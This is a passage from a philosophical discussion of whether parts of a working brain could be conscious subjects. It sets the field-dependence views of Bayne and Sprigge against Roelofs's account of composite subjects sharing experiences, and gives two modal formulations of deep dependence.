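Bayne and colleagues ask whether an island's experiences would belong to a second subject or to the patient, who would then have two streams of consciousness. If they belonged to the patient, this would contradict the assumption with which Bayne begins his main argument for field-dependence, that all of a person's experiences at a time are parts of a single total experience. He could keep the assumption by counting two subjects. The island's experiences would then form a small total experience of their own, and field-dependence would be unaffected.

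### A component still at work

None of this settles whether a component might have experiences while it is still part of a working brain. The argument about the isolated tissue relied on the claim that the tissue no longer contributes to a whole of the right kind, which is false before the operation. At that stage, the hearing of the bell occurs together with the sight of the tree, as deep dependence requires, and the only question is who has the hearing.

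The obvious answer is that the listener has the experience and her auditory cortex does not. In *Combining Minds*, Roelofs distinguishes two easily confused ideas, that an experience can have smaller experiences as parts and that a conscious subject can be composed of other conscious subjects. Most people accept the first. They agree, for example, that the sight of a garden includes the sight of a tree, but they do not conclude that there is also a subject who sees only the tree. Roelofs argues that the second, more surprising arrangement is possible, but does not claim that people actually have conscious parts.

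Holism seems to make that arrangement harder to understand. If hearing the bell as the listener does requires also seeing a tree, then a component subject that hears only the bell apparently could not hear it in exactly that way.

Roelofs argues that two subjects can share a single token experience if one is part of the other. Philosophers have often thought that this would destroy the privacy of experience, since one subject's experience would also belong to another. Roelofs replies that a weaker form of privacy is enough, and that it still lets a composite subject share the experiences of its parts. On this view, the component and the listener share a single experience of hearing the bell, although only the listener also sees the tree.

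Whether deep dependence rules this out depends on how we state it. Let Qx mean, as before, that an experience *x* has exactly this character. Let Rxs mean that *x* occurs with the sight of a tree in the total experience of a subject *s*. Deep dependence might then be either of these claims:

- Weaker: □∀x(if Qx, then there is a subject *s* such that Rxs)
- Stronger: □∀x∀s(if Qx and *s* has *x*, then Rxs)

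The weaker claim requires only that the hearing occur with the sight of a tree in the listener's total experience, so the component could share the hearing without seeing a tree. The stronger claim rules this out, because it requires every subject who has the hearing to see a tree as well. The drawings, colours and illusions that holists appeal to do not help us choose between the two claims, since each involves only one known subject.

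The stronger claim is closer to Sprigge's view. He thought that belonging to a certain whole was part of how the bell sounds to the person hearing it. If the component does not experience that whole, it is hard to see how the tree could be part of how the bell sounds to the component.

As in Roelofs's comparison with the cat behind a fence, the component might hear the bell as part of something larger without experiencing the rest of it. The sound would then have the same character for the component as for the listener, but a subject could hear a sound of that character without seeing any tree. Roelofs can therefore accommodate a kind of interdependence among experiences, but not the kind Sprigge believed in.

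Roelofs wants the experiences of the component subjects, together with the relations between them, to explain fully what the composite subject experiences. A holist may also object that this explanation runs in the wrong direction, because the parts owe their character to the whole. Roelofs replies that an explanation can run in the opposite direction from the dependence it reveals. For example, the two hemispheres of Brentano's sphere exist only because the sphere does, yet someone who knew the exact shape and position of each hemisphere could work out the shape of the sphere.

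If Roelofs is right that such sharing is possible, a component might have an experience while it functions as part of the brain and lose that experience when a surgeon separates it from the rest. The children's recordings therefore don't show that the isolated hemisphere was never a subject. Perhaps it shared some of the child's experiences until the surgeon disconnected it, and then fell into something like a permanent sleep.

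Studies of people who have lost a hemisphere, or have had one temporarily put to sleep with an anaesthetic, suggest that a single hemisphere can support consciousness if it keeps its connections with the deeper structures. It does not follow that this hemisphere was already a component subject when both were working, because Bayne's point about the shortened football match applies here as well. A hemisphere that supports a subject after the operation may have been only part of what supported one before it.
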